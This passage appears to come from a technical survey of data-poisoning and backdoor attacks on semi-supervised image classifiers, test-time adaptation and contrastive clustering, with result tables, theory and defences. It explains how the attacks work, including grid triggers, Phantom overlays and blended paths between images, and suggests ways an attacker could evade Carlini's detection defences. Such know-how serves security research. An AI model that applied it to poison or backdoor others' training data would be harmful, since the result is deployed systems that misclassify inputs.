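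Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor with blends like those Carlini used to carry a label to a single image. They took ten images of the target class and faded in a bright grid over ten steps, which gave them 100 poisoned images. All 100 received the desired label, but the backdoor worked poorly, probably because the grid in many of the blends was too faint for the network to learn much from it.

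### How the distribution of guesses affects a backdoor

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that simple attacks can be highly effective if they influence how the model's guesses for the poisoned images are distributed among the classes. FixMatch trains only on guesses above a confidence threshold, which may explain this. Suppose that, of 500 poisoned ship images, the network confidently labels 300 "ship" and 50 something else, while the other 150 fall below the threshold. Among the 350 images in use, the trigger appears with the label "ship" 86% of the time, so the network starts to treat it as a sign of a ship. This raises its confidence about the remaining 150. As some of them pass the threshold, they strengthen the link, which helps more of them pass.

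Suppose the attacker has changed the images so much that the network confidently labels 120 of them "ship" and 230 as other classes. The trigger then goes with "ship" only 34% of the time, so the feedback may never start. In supervised learning, all 500 images have the target label from the first step, so the attack doesn't depend on this feedback.

Feng and Li describe another way semi-supervised learning can help an attacker. A supervised network may tie the trigger too closely to the images in which it appeared, so it has little effect on other classes. Semi-supervised methods penalise the network for depending on such details, which may help the trigger work on other classes.

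If a trigger is unnecessary when an image's content is easy to recognise, an attacker might also gain from making the ships slightly harder to recognise, as long as most of the confident guesses are still "ship". A slightly altered ship is still close to the original in pixels and still shows a ship, so it satisfies the smoothness assumption. But the changes may move it from the middle of the ship cluster towards the decision boundary, where such images fill the sparse region that low-density separation relies on. Once the attacker adds the trigger to other classes, the cluster assumption fails in the same way as with the grid.

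The distribution of guessed labels also helps explain the results for DeHiB and the grid attack. DeHiB fails when too few of its disguised images receive the target label. The grid attack gets enough correct guesses without any disguise, but the content of frog and ship images may be so clear that the network can classify them without learning the trigger.

### Faint overlays that lower accuracy

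Planting a backdoor is easier than lowering accuracy on normal images, because the network can learn the trigger while its ordinary accuracy stays almost unchanged. To lower that accuracy, an attacker has to counteract the clean images that make up most of the data. Knauer and colleagues attempt this with Phantom, which hides traces of labelled images inside other pictures.

The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph, such as a snake, and two images that are probably in the labelled set, such as a cat and a tiger. They crop these two images to half their width, place them side by side and blend the result into the snake photograph pixel by pixel, as in Carlini's attack. The overlay usually makes up 10% of the blend, so people still see a snake.

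Early in training, the network has largely memorised the few labelled images and responds strongly to any trace of them, so it may guess "cat" or "tiger" with high confidence. It then trains on the whole image with that label. Because 90% of each pixel's brightness comes from the snake, the network learns to associate snakes with the wrong label. High confidence also brings these images into training before most clean ones, so the mistake can influence the guesses for genuine snakes.

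A Phantom image satisfies the smoothness assumption in pixel space, since it is very close to an ordinary snake photograph and has the same true label. But the network's features, which depend heavily on the labelled images at this stage, place it near the labelled cat. This breaks the cluster assumption in feature space, because two classes share a cluster. FixMatch then trains on altered copies of the image, which spreads the wrong label to nearby inputs.

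#### How much accuracy falls

Knauer and colleagues say that poisoning 5% of the unlabelled data reduces accuracy "by 10%". The results show that they mean percentage points, and that the figure applies only to some methods and datasets:

| Training data | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 74.75% | 79.64% | 89.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | 64.85% | 68.71% | 83.68% |
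| CIFAR-10, 50% poisoned, more visible overlay | 23.77% | 46.85% | 36.11% |
| CIFAR-10, labelled images only | 32.23% | 26.00% | 26.00% |
| STL-10, no attack | 63.20% | 78.90% | 66.83% |
| STL-10, 5% poisoned | 60.34% | 74.16% | 61.63% |

On CIFAR-10, 5% poisoning lowered accuracy by 9.9 points for MixMatch, 10.9 for UDA and 5.4 for FixMatch. On STL-10, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 5.2 points. For UDA on four other datasets, the drop ranged from 5.4 points on German traffic signs to 15.9 on SVHN. The standard deviation across repeated runs averaged 2.6 points, so some of the smaller drops may be partly due to chance.

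Phantom also needs far more images than a backdoor does. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 takes about 2,500 images, compared with 100 for Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid. When half the data were poisoned, MixMatch did worse than it would have with no unlabelled images. The other two methods still gained something from the clean half.

#### Evidence that the labelled images matter

Knauer and colleagues compared several ways of spoiling 10% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images for UDA, which had an accuracy of 79.64% without an attack:

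| What happens to 10% of the images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker removes them | 77.01% |
| The attacker replaces them with black images | 89.06% |
| The attacker uses blends in the style of Carlini | 81.03% |
| The overlay contains only unlabelled images | 79.92% |
| The overlay contains one labelled and three unlabelled images | 71.72% |
| The overlay contains two labelled images | 67.15% |

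The damage came from traces of images that the network had memorised, not from faint extra content in itself, since an overlay without labelled images had practically no effect. Carlini's blends didn't lower accuracy either, probably because they connect only a few images and so affect too little of the data.

Oddly, the black images raised accuracy by 9.4 points, nearly as much as Phantom lowered it at the 5% rate. Knauer and colleagues suggest that the images had a regularising effect, meaning they discouraged the network from overfitting. The gain also suggests that UDA wasn't performing at its best in these tests, and a better-tuned version might lose more or less accuracy under attack.

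The attack lowered the three methods' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 to 5.9 points even when the attacker guessed poorly which images were labelled. Only 10% of the guessed images were labelled, and these made up only 10% of the labelled set.

The attacker also needs to know roughly how the developer divides images into classes. If the developer uses only three broad classes, including "mechanical", an attacker who expects all ten CIFAR-10 classes might lay a ship and a truck over an aeroplane. The guessed label would then be "mechanical", which is still correct for the aeroplane. Accuracy didn't fall in a test of this mismatch. When the attacker knew only the three broad classes and the developer used all ten, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average.

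Knauer and colleagues also uploaded poisoned images to private accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest and downloaded them again. The faint overlay survived the platforms' image processing, such as compression. Across the three platforms and three methods, accuracy was between 5 and 26 points lower than without an attack. For FixMatch and MixMatch, the downloaded images lowered accuracy more than the same images had before upload.

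### Triggers in clustering without labels

Some systems group images without any labels, even guessed ones. Deep contrastive clustering, for example, trains a network to give two altered copies of each image similar features, different from those of other images, and to place both copies in the same cluster. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can use unlabelled images to plant a backdoor in such a system too.

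The trigger is a small patch at a random position in the image. If the patch survives in both altered copies, the network can match them by the patch rather than by the image's content. Images with the same patch therefore acquire similar features. The second training goal then pushes them into the same cluster, which strengthens the connection. Cluster assignments work here much like guessed labels in FixMatch.

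In the main experiments, each class has its own patch during training. One dog breed might have a red patch and another a blue one. At test time, the attacker gives images the patch of a different class. The table shows clustering accuracy, the share of images placed in the cluster for their class, first for clean images and then for images with the wrong patch. ImageNet-10 has ten clearly different classes, and ImageNet-Dogs has 15 dog breeds.

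| Dataset | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-10 | 88.9% → 86.8% | 88.4% → 73.3% | 90.2% → 58.4% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 40.5% → 16.7% | 25.1% → 10.1% | 35.1% → 7.2% |
| STL-10 | 78.7% → 9.3% | 76.5% → 10.4% | 74.5% → 8.4% |

Adding the patches to test images lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so the damage didn't come simply from covering part of the picture. The backdoor also stayed hidden in most cases, because the poisoned model was about as accurate on clean images as a clean model. The exception was ImageNet-Dogs at 10% poisoning, where accuracy on clean images fell from 36.6% to 25.1%.

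The STL-10 accuracies of 8.4% and 9.3% probably don't mean that images were assigned to clusters at random, even though random guessing would score about 10%. Researchers calculate accuracy by first matching each cluster to a class. With ten clusters and ten classes, the best match always gives at least 10%, so the lower figures are possible only if Zhou and colleagues kept the match from the clean images. Under that match, if a patch moves a whole class into another class's cluster, the accuracy for that class is zero even though its images are still grouped together.

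Another measure, normalised mutual information, shows how much information the clusters give about the classes, however researchers match the two. On STL-10 with 10% poisoning, it fell from 68.5 to 43.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, which means much of the grouping survived. On ImageNet-Dogs, it fell from 40.6 to 6.4, and little of the grouping remained.

The training images with a given patch all belong to one class, so they satisfy the cluster assumption. At test time, the attacker violates this assumption by adding the same patch to images of other classes. If a developer labels each cluster by majority vote, as in Rigollet's method, those images will get the wrong label even if every vote is correct.

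To give each class its own patch, the attacker must know each image's class, even though the clustering system uses no labels. A simpler version poisons only one class, which requires less sorting. On ImageNet-10 at 10% poisoning, this version reduced accuracy from 89.3% on clean images to 80.5% on triggered ones, compared with 73.3% when every class had a patch.

Patches of 50 by 50 pixels lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy was 82.9% with 40-pixel patches and 79.4% with 60-pixel patches. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cropping and other alterations weaken a smaller patch, while a larger one interferes with the image's content. Their patches leave part of the image uncovered, unlike Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid, but Zhou and colleagues poisoned 50 times as large a share of the data.

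## Whether the weakness lies in the assumptions themselves

Attacks on unlabelled data work against many algorithms, and Carlini concludes that they exploit the principle behind semi-supervised learning rather than a flaw in any one method. In supervised learning, developers use labelled examples to specify what the model should do, though not how to do it. They don't fully specify even what it should do in semi-supervised learning, because the model supplies most of the labels itself.

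The argument that an attacker can poison any learner of this kind has four premises:

1. The labels it assigns depend on where the unlabelled points lie.
2. A few added points can change the density where natural data are sparse.
3. The labelled examples are too few to correct the result.
4. Nobody inspects the unlabelled data.

Only the first holds for every semi-supervised learner. The others depend on the data, the algorithm and the developer.

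### Labels depend on the unlabelled points

Unlabelled data are useful to a learner only if they can change the labels it assigns. Suppose a learner labels an input x\* "ship" after training with one unlabelled set and "frog" after training with another, with everything else about the training the same. We can turn the first set into the second by adding or removing one example at a time, and the label must change at some step. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, there is therefore at least one unlabelled dataset in which a single example decides the label of x\*.

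But it may take thousands of examples to cause such a switch in the developer's own dataset. The median of a thousand incomes also depends on the data, but changing ten incomes barely moves it, whereas a single billionaire can greatly raise the mean. Clustering rules also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in the data. In Villani and colleagues' tests, one attack destroyed the clusters produced by single linkage but left those produced by Ward's method intact.

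Connor and Emanuele also point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can influence a guessed label only through the image's content. So the premise is true, but we can't infer from it how many examples an attacker needs or whether the attacker can choose the resulting label.

### A few points can fill a sparse region

A calculation of my own shows why this premise sounds plausible in high dimensions. Suppose an attacker wants to join two clusters with a tube of length 1 and radius 0.1. The learner accepts the connection if the density inside the tube is 1, which is the density of data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The share of the data that the tube must hold is then equal to its volume:

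| Dimensions | Share of the data in the tube | Points per 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 1,571 |
| 5 | 0.00049 | 25 |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00016 |

In two dimensions, the attacker needs a fifth of the data. In ten, a single point is thousands of times more than enough.

The density of 1 used in this calculation is too low for real data, which are far denser near a low-dimensional surface, so a learner that looks for dense regions can set a higher threshold. Suppose the data lie in ten dimensions but within 0.1 of a flat square of side 1. Ignoring the edges, they fill a volume of only 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so their density is about 25 million. A tube with that density holds 8% of the data, or about 4,000 points per 50,000. If the learner accepts a connection at a hundredth of that density, the attacker needs about 40. The number of points needed therefore depends heavily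 on the threshold, Rigollet's λ, and high dimension alone doesn't ensure that a few points are enough to form a bridge.

Learners that follow chains of neighbours are easier to fool, because an attacker only needs to add a line of points between two clusters, not fill the volume between them. If 100 million points are spread over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical spacing is about 0.16. Six evenly spaced points can then cross a gap of length 1 in steps shorter than that.

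A learner can also ignore thin connections, as Rigollet's does, but it can then miss real ones. Suppose two groups of images belong to the same class, and 50 unusual images out of 50,000 link them. In another dataset, the groups belong to different classes, and an attacker has added 50 images that look just like those links. Because the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, a learner that joins the groups to keep the real connection will also accept the attacker's. No algorithm can get both cases right unless the labels reveal the difference.

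I think this is the best argument that the weakness is inherent, but it applies only to attacks that imitate a connection useful to the learner. A developer who doesn't need thin connections can ignore them and lose little.

Neural networks don't estimate density explicitly, so these calculations don't apply to them directly, and the evidence about them is experimental. Carlini's attack on FixMatch usually succeeded with 50 blended images, but it often failed with the same number when the images left one end of the path nearly empty. Some attacks, such as Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid backdoor, don't need to fill a gap.

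### The labels are too few to correct the result

Labels could reveal a false bridge only if they are in the right place. Suppose a correct label protects a target image only if it falls among the nearest 0.002% of the data, or one image in 50,000. The chance that 4,000 random labels all miss that region is 92%. If an attack instead corrupts a region containing 1% of the data, 4,000 random labels are practically certain to include some from it. Preventing widespread damage should therefore take far fewer labels than protecting every image.

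This fits Carlini's tests at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Across MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the attack succeeded in 35 of 48 attempts with 40 labels, 30 with 250 and 26 with 4,000. But the extra labels made hardly any difference for FixMatch.

Having too few labels can cause training to go wrong even without an attacker. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) tracked FreeMatch, a method with an adjustable confidence threshold, on CIFAR-100 with one label per class. Over about a million training steps, an average of 92% of the model's guesses passed the threshold, and the loss on them stayed high. The paper concludes that the network overfitted the 100 labelled images almost at once and then trained on mostly wrong guesses until the end. It proposes an alternative, VAST, which bases its guesses on the geometry of the labelled set instead of the model's confidence.

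#### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini also compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, using ten models for each result. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, and never against one of them, Mean Teacher. These older methods reached an accuracy of about 60% at best.

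To test whether accuracy affected vulnerability, Carlini deliberately reduced the accuracy of the three newer methods to between 70% and 80% by training smaller networks for fewer steps. Across all these models, attacks clearly tended to succeed more often on the more accurate ones. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more meaning from the unlabelled data, and expects further progress in training to worsen the problem.

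This is consistent with the results for more labels. A better method learns more from its guesses about unlabeled data, while extra labels reduce how much the model has to guess.

The comparison may be confounded. Carlini developed the attack mainly against the newer methods and acknowledges that it may suit them better, but considers this unlikely because the attack is simple. Shorter training also gives the wrong label less time to spread. In the FixMatch run that Carlini plotted, the target didn't start to change class until epoch 80, so a shorter run might have ended before the attack could work, whatever the model's accuracy.

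Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor results give some support to Carlini's finding. Across five methods, I calculated that accuracy without an attack correlated with the grid attack's success at about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.97 on SVHN. But the methods also differed in the brightness of the grid and the number of labels, with 4,000 for MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and 100 for the rest. The attack can also succeed without high accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the models classified only 71% to 73% of ordinary images correctly, yet the backdoor succeeded 92% to 97% of the time.

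Ordinary contamination gives a different picture. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) tested methods on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels while raising the proportion of unlabelled images from classes that the labelled set doesn't contain:

| Method | Accuracy at 0% unseen classes | Accuracy at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 42.2% | 42.2% |
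| Lee's guessed labels | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| FixMatch | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| FreeMatch | 45.5% | 35.4% |
| SoftMatch | 45.5% | 40.8% |

FixMatch ended up far less accurate than a model trained without unlabelled data. Lee's method lost almost no accuracy, but it had gained none from the unlabelled images. SoftMatch was more accurate than FixMatch on clean data and much less sensitive to bad data, so higher accuracy doesn't have to bring greater sensitivity. However, nobody chose these images to mislead the model, and a method that tolerates unfamiliar classes may still be vulnerable to a path of images that an attacker has carefully built.

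### Nobody inspects the unlabelled data

This premise is about developers' habits. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe training "without any inspection" as the key feature of semi-supervised learning, but neither the smoothness nor the cluster assumption rules out inspection. The obstacle is cost, which a developer can reduce by having people check only the examples that an automatic filter flags.

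Some developers already select their unlabelled data. For *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted 500,000 images resembling those in CIFAR-10. They started with 80 million images, most of which didn't fit any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They scored the images with a classifier and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class. They also removed any image close to a CIFAR-10 test image.

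That procedure might disrupt Carlini's path, because a half-frog, half-ship image could score too low for either class. Removing images close to the test set would also exclude the target, but only if the developer knows which inputs an attacker might care about. An image of a horse with a faint grid would probably pass both checks.

### Models that adapt after deployment

If the weakness comes from relying on unlabelled inputs, it should also appear outside ordinary semi-supervised training, for example in test-time adaptation. There, a deployed classifier keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives, which may differ from the training images because of snow or camera noise. One such method, TENT, minimises the entropy of the model's outputs, as Grandvalet and Bengio did during training. Anyone who sends an image to a service that adapts this way can influence how it classifies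 other people's images.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, put malicious images into batches of 200 and tried to make the model assign one unaltered image to a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, ten malicious images were enough in at least 92.8% of attempts for each of six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, ten were enough in only 23% to 26% of attempts, and 40 were enough in 83% to 93%.

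The attack works mainly through batch normalisation, a step inside the network that subtracts the batch's mean from each internal value and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one of these values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary images. If ten images in a batch of 200 have a value of 10, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.39. An ordinary image's value of 0.3 then becomes (0.3 − 0.5)/2.39, or −0.08, so its sign changes even though nobody altered that image.

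This weakness has little to do with clusters or entropy. The method most vulnerable to attack only recalculated the means and standard deviations. The attack succeeded against it 99.5% of the time on ImageNet-C, compared with 98.7% for TENT. Wu and colleagues' results therefore support the general claim that predictions depend on other unlabelled inputs, but aren't evidence against the cluster assumption. The attacker also knew the model's current weights and could see the other users' images, which Wu and colleagues admit might be difficult in practice.

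#### A weaker attacker

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who knows only the network's design and initial weights, can't see other users' images, and has to act while the model is adapting. The attacker queries the service, trains a copy of the model to imitate the answers, then uses the copy to design malicious images.

They tested two kinds of image. The first makes the model spread its probability across all the classes except the right one. Entropy minimisation then concentrates that probability on one of the wrong classes. In terms of low-density separation, the attacker places points on the decision boundary and the learner moves the boundary away from them. The second kind makes the model assign high probability to a single wrong class. The table shows the error on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, which was 43.8%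 without any adaptation.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Undecided images | Confidently wrong images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Under attack, TENT did much worse than a model that never adapted, whereas CoTTA and ROID kept almost all the benefit of adapting. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the risk, and these results support that conclusion for the better methods.

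They then added protections to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Ignoring images the model was unsure about reduced the error from 73.9% to 35.9% for the first kind of attack, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% for the second. Requiring consistent outputs for altered copies of an image reduced both to 24% or less. Averaging the model's weights over time reduced both to about 20%, close to the error without an attack.

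FixMatch also has a confidence threshold and trains on altered copies, yet Carlini's attack usually succeeds against it. One likely reason is that Su and colleagues' attacker tries to raise the error on everyone's images, while Carlini's needs only one image to be misclassified. The adapting model also starts with what it learned from a fully labelled training set. The protections may therefore prevent general damage without securing every input.

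Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, aim at this kind of narrow target. They observe that pushing some inputs into a class also pulls in similar, harmless inputs, which makes the class suspiciously common. Their attack changes the prediction only for inputs that contain a trigger and keeps the overall mix of predictions close to normal. They report high success rates on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

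### Unlabelled data can make classifiers more robust

Unlabelled data are a source of risk, but they can also help a classifier withstand adversarial examples. A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout a small region around each input, and a developer can train for that stability without knowing the input's true label.

Carmon and colleagues used a method called robust self-training:

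1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess a label for each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new classifier on all the images, penalising any change in its output when an attacker alters an image slightly.

Robust training on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gave 55.4% accuracy under attack. The same kind of training with the 500,000 unlabelled images added gave 62.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

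Knowing the true labels of the extra images made little difference. On SVHN, with changes of up to 4 steps, 531,000 extra images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with true ones. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images gave better robustness than 50,000 labels alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly found that unlabelled images provided more than 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled ones.

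Carmon and colleagues also proved a result for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. Learning a robust classifier from labelled examples alone can take far more of them than learning an ordinary one. With self-training, the extra examples can all be unlabelled. Self-training then needs no more labels than an ordinary classifier, though their bound requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding supervised bound requires labelled ones. The two classes are far apart compared with their spread, so the cluster assumption holds.

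If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant and the rest are noise, the theory requires twice as many relevant ones, or four times as many in total. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, robustness still improved noticeably when half the images were random pictures, but random pictures are much less dangerous than poisoned ones.

In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) trained robust classifiers with far fewer labels. Their method adjusts the strength of the adversarial changes to each training image. The table compares its best version with FixMatch under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

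| Dataset and labels | FixMatch, unaltered | FixMatch, attacked | Robust method, unaltered | Robust method, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.08% | 0.00% | 84.61% | 52.00% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 97.40% | 0.00% | 93.68% | 53.21% |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 59.72% | 0.00% | 53.99% | 25.79% |

The robustness comes from the training penalty, not from the unlabelled data alone. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images without the penalty, the classifier was 96.4% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under attack.

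### Why robustness doesn't prevent poisoning

Robustness to altered inputs concerns a finished classifier f. For an input x with true label y, it means that

f(x′) = y for every x′ within a distance ε of x

Resistance to poisoning concerns the training process. Let f_U be the classifier that results from the unlabelled set U, and let P be the examples an attacker adds. The process resists m added examples at x if

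f_(U ∪ P)(x) = f_U(x) for every P with at most m examples

A learner can resist poisoned unlabelled data without being robust to small changes in its inputs, or vice versa. A network trained only on labelled images is unaffected by poisoned unlabelled data, yet Yang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network misclassified every image under attack. Conversely, suppose an attacker has caused a training program to label a ship "frog". Robust training then teaches the network to answer "frog" for every image within ε of the ship, which makes the wrong answer more stable. On a test set of 10,000 images, this one mistake would lower measured robustness by 0.01 percentage points.

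How easily this could happen depends on where the guessed labels come from. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model that guesses the labels trains only on the labelled set. Carlini's path would probably fail against this procedure, because the model never trains on the blends and a label can't spread from one to the next. Ye and colleagues instead take their guesses from an ordinary FixMatch model trained on both labelled and unlabelled images. An attacker who poisoned that model could pass the wrong label on to the robust classifier, although Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

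The grid backdoor could get past either procedure because it relies on correct guesses and changes CIFAR-10 pixels by 20 steps, more than the 8 steps that these robust classifiers train against.

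## Detecting and resisting poisoned unlabelled data

Every defence assumes that poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones in a particular way, such as lying unusually close together or containing fine repeating patterns. An attacker who knows the assumption can look for poison that doesn't differ in that way. The published defences work well against the attacks their designers had in mind, but hardly anyone has tested them against an attacker who knows the defence.

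### Searching the data for a path

Carlini's pixel blends all lie on a straight line between two photographs. Three ordinary photographs almost never lie on one line, so a program can look for the attack by testing random triples of unlabelled images. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, about one triple in 125 million consists entirely of poisoned images, and Carlini found the blends in under ten minutes on a graphics processor. But if an attacker hid 50 blends among a billion images, only one triple in 8 × 10²¹ would consist entirely of blends. That is too few to find by random sampling, so the program would first have to narrow the search to similar images.

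A slightly tolerant test would still detect the line if the attacker added a little noise. If the source and target differ by 60 brightness steps per pixel value, noise of one step moves a blend off the line by less than 2% of the path's length. A curved path does avoid detection, and Carlini acknowledges that the test can't find images from a generative adversarial network.

Carlini's second defence groups the images by pixel distance, merging the closest groups until the remaining distances exceed a cut-off, and then deletes the largest group. The blends are so similar that they end up in one group, and deleting it stopped the attack completely. But an attacker could move the blends apart in pixel distance by shifting each one a few pixels or changing its colours slightly. The network would still place them close together, because FixMatch trains it to treat shifted copies as the same image.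 An attacker could also add a larger group of near-identical harmless images, which the developer would delete instead of the blends.

### Watching how predictions change

Carlini's third defence tracks how predictions change during training instead of examining the images. Many other images influence the guessed label of an ordinary unlabelled image, while the label of an image on the path depends mostly on its neighbours there. If one image influences another, a change in the model's prediction for the first should soon be followed by a similar change for the second.

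Let fᵢ(u) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives unlabelled example u after epoch i, and let ∂fᵢ(u) = fᵢ₊₁(u) − fᵢ(u) be the change during the next epoch. For each example, the program records

μ^(a,b)(u) = [∂f_a(u), ∂f_(a+1)(u), …, ∂f_(b−1)(u), f_b(u)]

With K epochs, the influence of u on v is

Influence(u, v) = ‖μ^(0,K−2)(u) − μ^(1,K−1)(v)‖²

The formula compares u's changes with v's changes one epoch later. A small value means strong influence, despite the name. Suppose the network gives three images these probabilities of "frog" over four epochs:

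| Image | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| v | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| w | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The changes in image v match those in u exactly, one epoch later, so the influence of u on v is 0. The influence of u on w is 0.17, counting only the "frog" probability.

Carlini averages this value over each example's five closest neighbours by influence. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, ordinary images averaged about 2 × 10⁻² and poisoned ones about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Every poisoned image was below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the two groups didn't overlap. Carlini reports the same separation in other runs with FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

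When the attack failed, the method still found every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 that is about 50 images, and training without them didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. At the same rate, it would flag a million clean images in a billion scraped ones, which one person working nonstop could check in 12 days at one second each. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, whose predictions naturally move together. Scraped data contain many duplicates, so the false alarm rate could be higher, but removing a duplicate does little harm.

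The developer has to train twice, once to find the poison and once after removing it. For FixMatch, that means about 40 hours instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and more than ten days on STL-10. The work of finding neighbours also grows with the square of the number of images. CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and a billion images would have 10¹⁸, so a web-scale version would need a faster way to find neighbours.

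Carlini expects future attacks to get past this defence but didn't try to build such an attack. An attacker would have to make the model's predictions on the path images depend on ordinary images as well as on each other, perhaps by mixing a different photograph into each blend. That would make the path less smooth, and the attack already worked less well with heavy noise. The defence also doesn't need to find every poisoned image, because removing half the path would leave wide gaps that might stop the label from spreading.

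The defence may miss backdoored images. A model labels an image of a horse with a faint grid "horse" because it resembles other horse images, as it would without the grid, so the model's predictions for that image may look normal for much of the training. Carlini tested the defence only on the path attack.

### Defences that need labels or clean data

Many defences for supervised learning, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, sort the training images by label and look for an odd subgroup within each class. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* points out that unlabelled data have no labels to sort by. A developer could use guessed labels instead, but these change during training, and the attacker chooses images to influence them.

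Newer methods often have the same limitation. *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, 2025) removes the need for a clean reference set but relies on target labels and training loss to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023) uses semi-supervised learning to erase backdoors that come from labelled data. This makes sense when the attacker has supplied wrong labels, because the network can replace them, but it would do little against the grid attack, which relies on correct guesses.

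Other defences use a small trusted set to decide how much weight to give each training example. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this approach as effective against corrupted labels. But a poisoned image of a horse with a grid also helps the network recognise ordinary horses, so a trusted set of clean images provides little reason to reduce the poisoned image's weight.

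Differentially private training limits how much any single example can change the model. With a privacy parameter ε, one added example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about e^ε, and *k* examples by e^(kε). If ε is 1, the limit is about 20 for three examples but about 5 × 10²¹ for 50, which is too large to offer any protection. Carlini therefore considers such defences useful only against attackers who add fewer than three to five examples.

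#### Five defences against the grid

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defences on their grid backdoor:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the clean labelled images.
- **Fine-pruning** first removes neurons that clean images don't activate.
- **Neural attention distillation** fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity.
- **Anti-backdoor learning** looks for examples whose loss falls unusually fast and trains the network to unlearn them.
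- **Strip** distorts each test image and flags it if the prediction hardly changes.

The table shows the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the target class, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. Strip is not included because it filters test images without changing the network.

| Data and method | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Anti-backdoor learning |
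| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1% (93.5%) | 81.5% (92.9%) | 82.6% (91.7%) | 64.0% (88.4%) | 89.3% (93.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3% (90.6%) | 76.8% (90.7%) | 81.8% (88.9%) | 61.3% (87.1%) | 86.1% (90.0%) |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1% (94.5%) | 95.2% (93.4%) | 98.1% (95.1%) | 92.1% (82.3%) | 97.1% (94.0%) |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7% (93.2%) | 79.4% (92.1%) | 80.8% (92.8%) | 80.4% (84.3%) | 84.1% (93.1%) |

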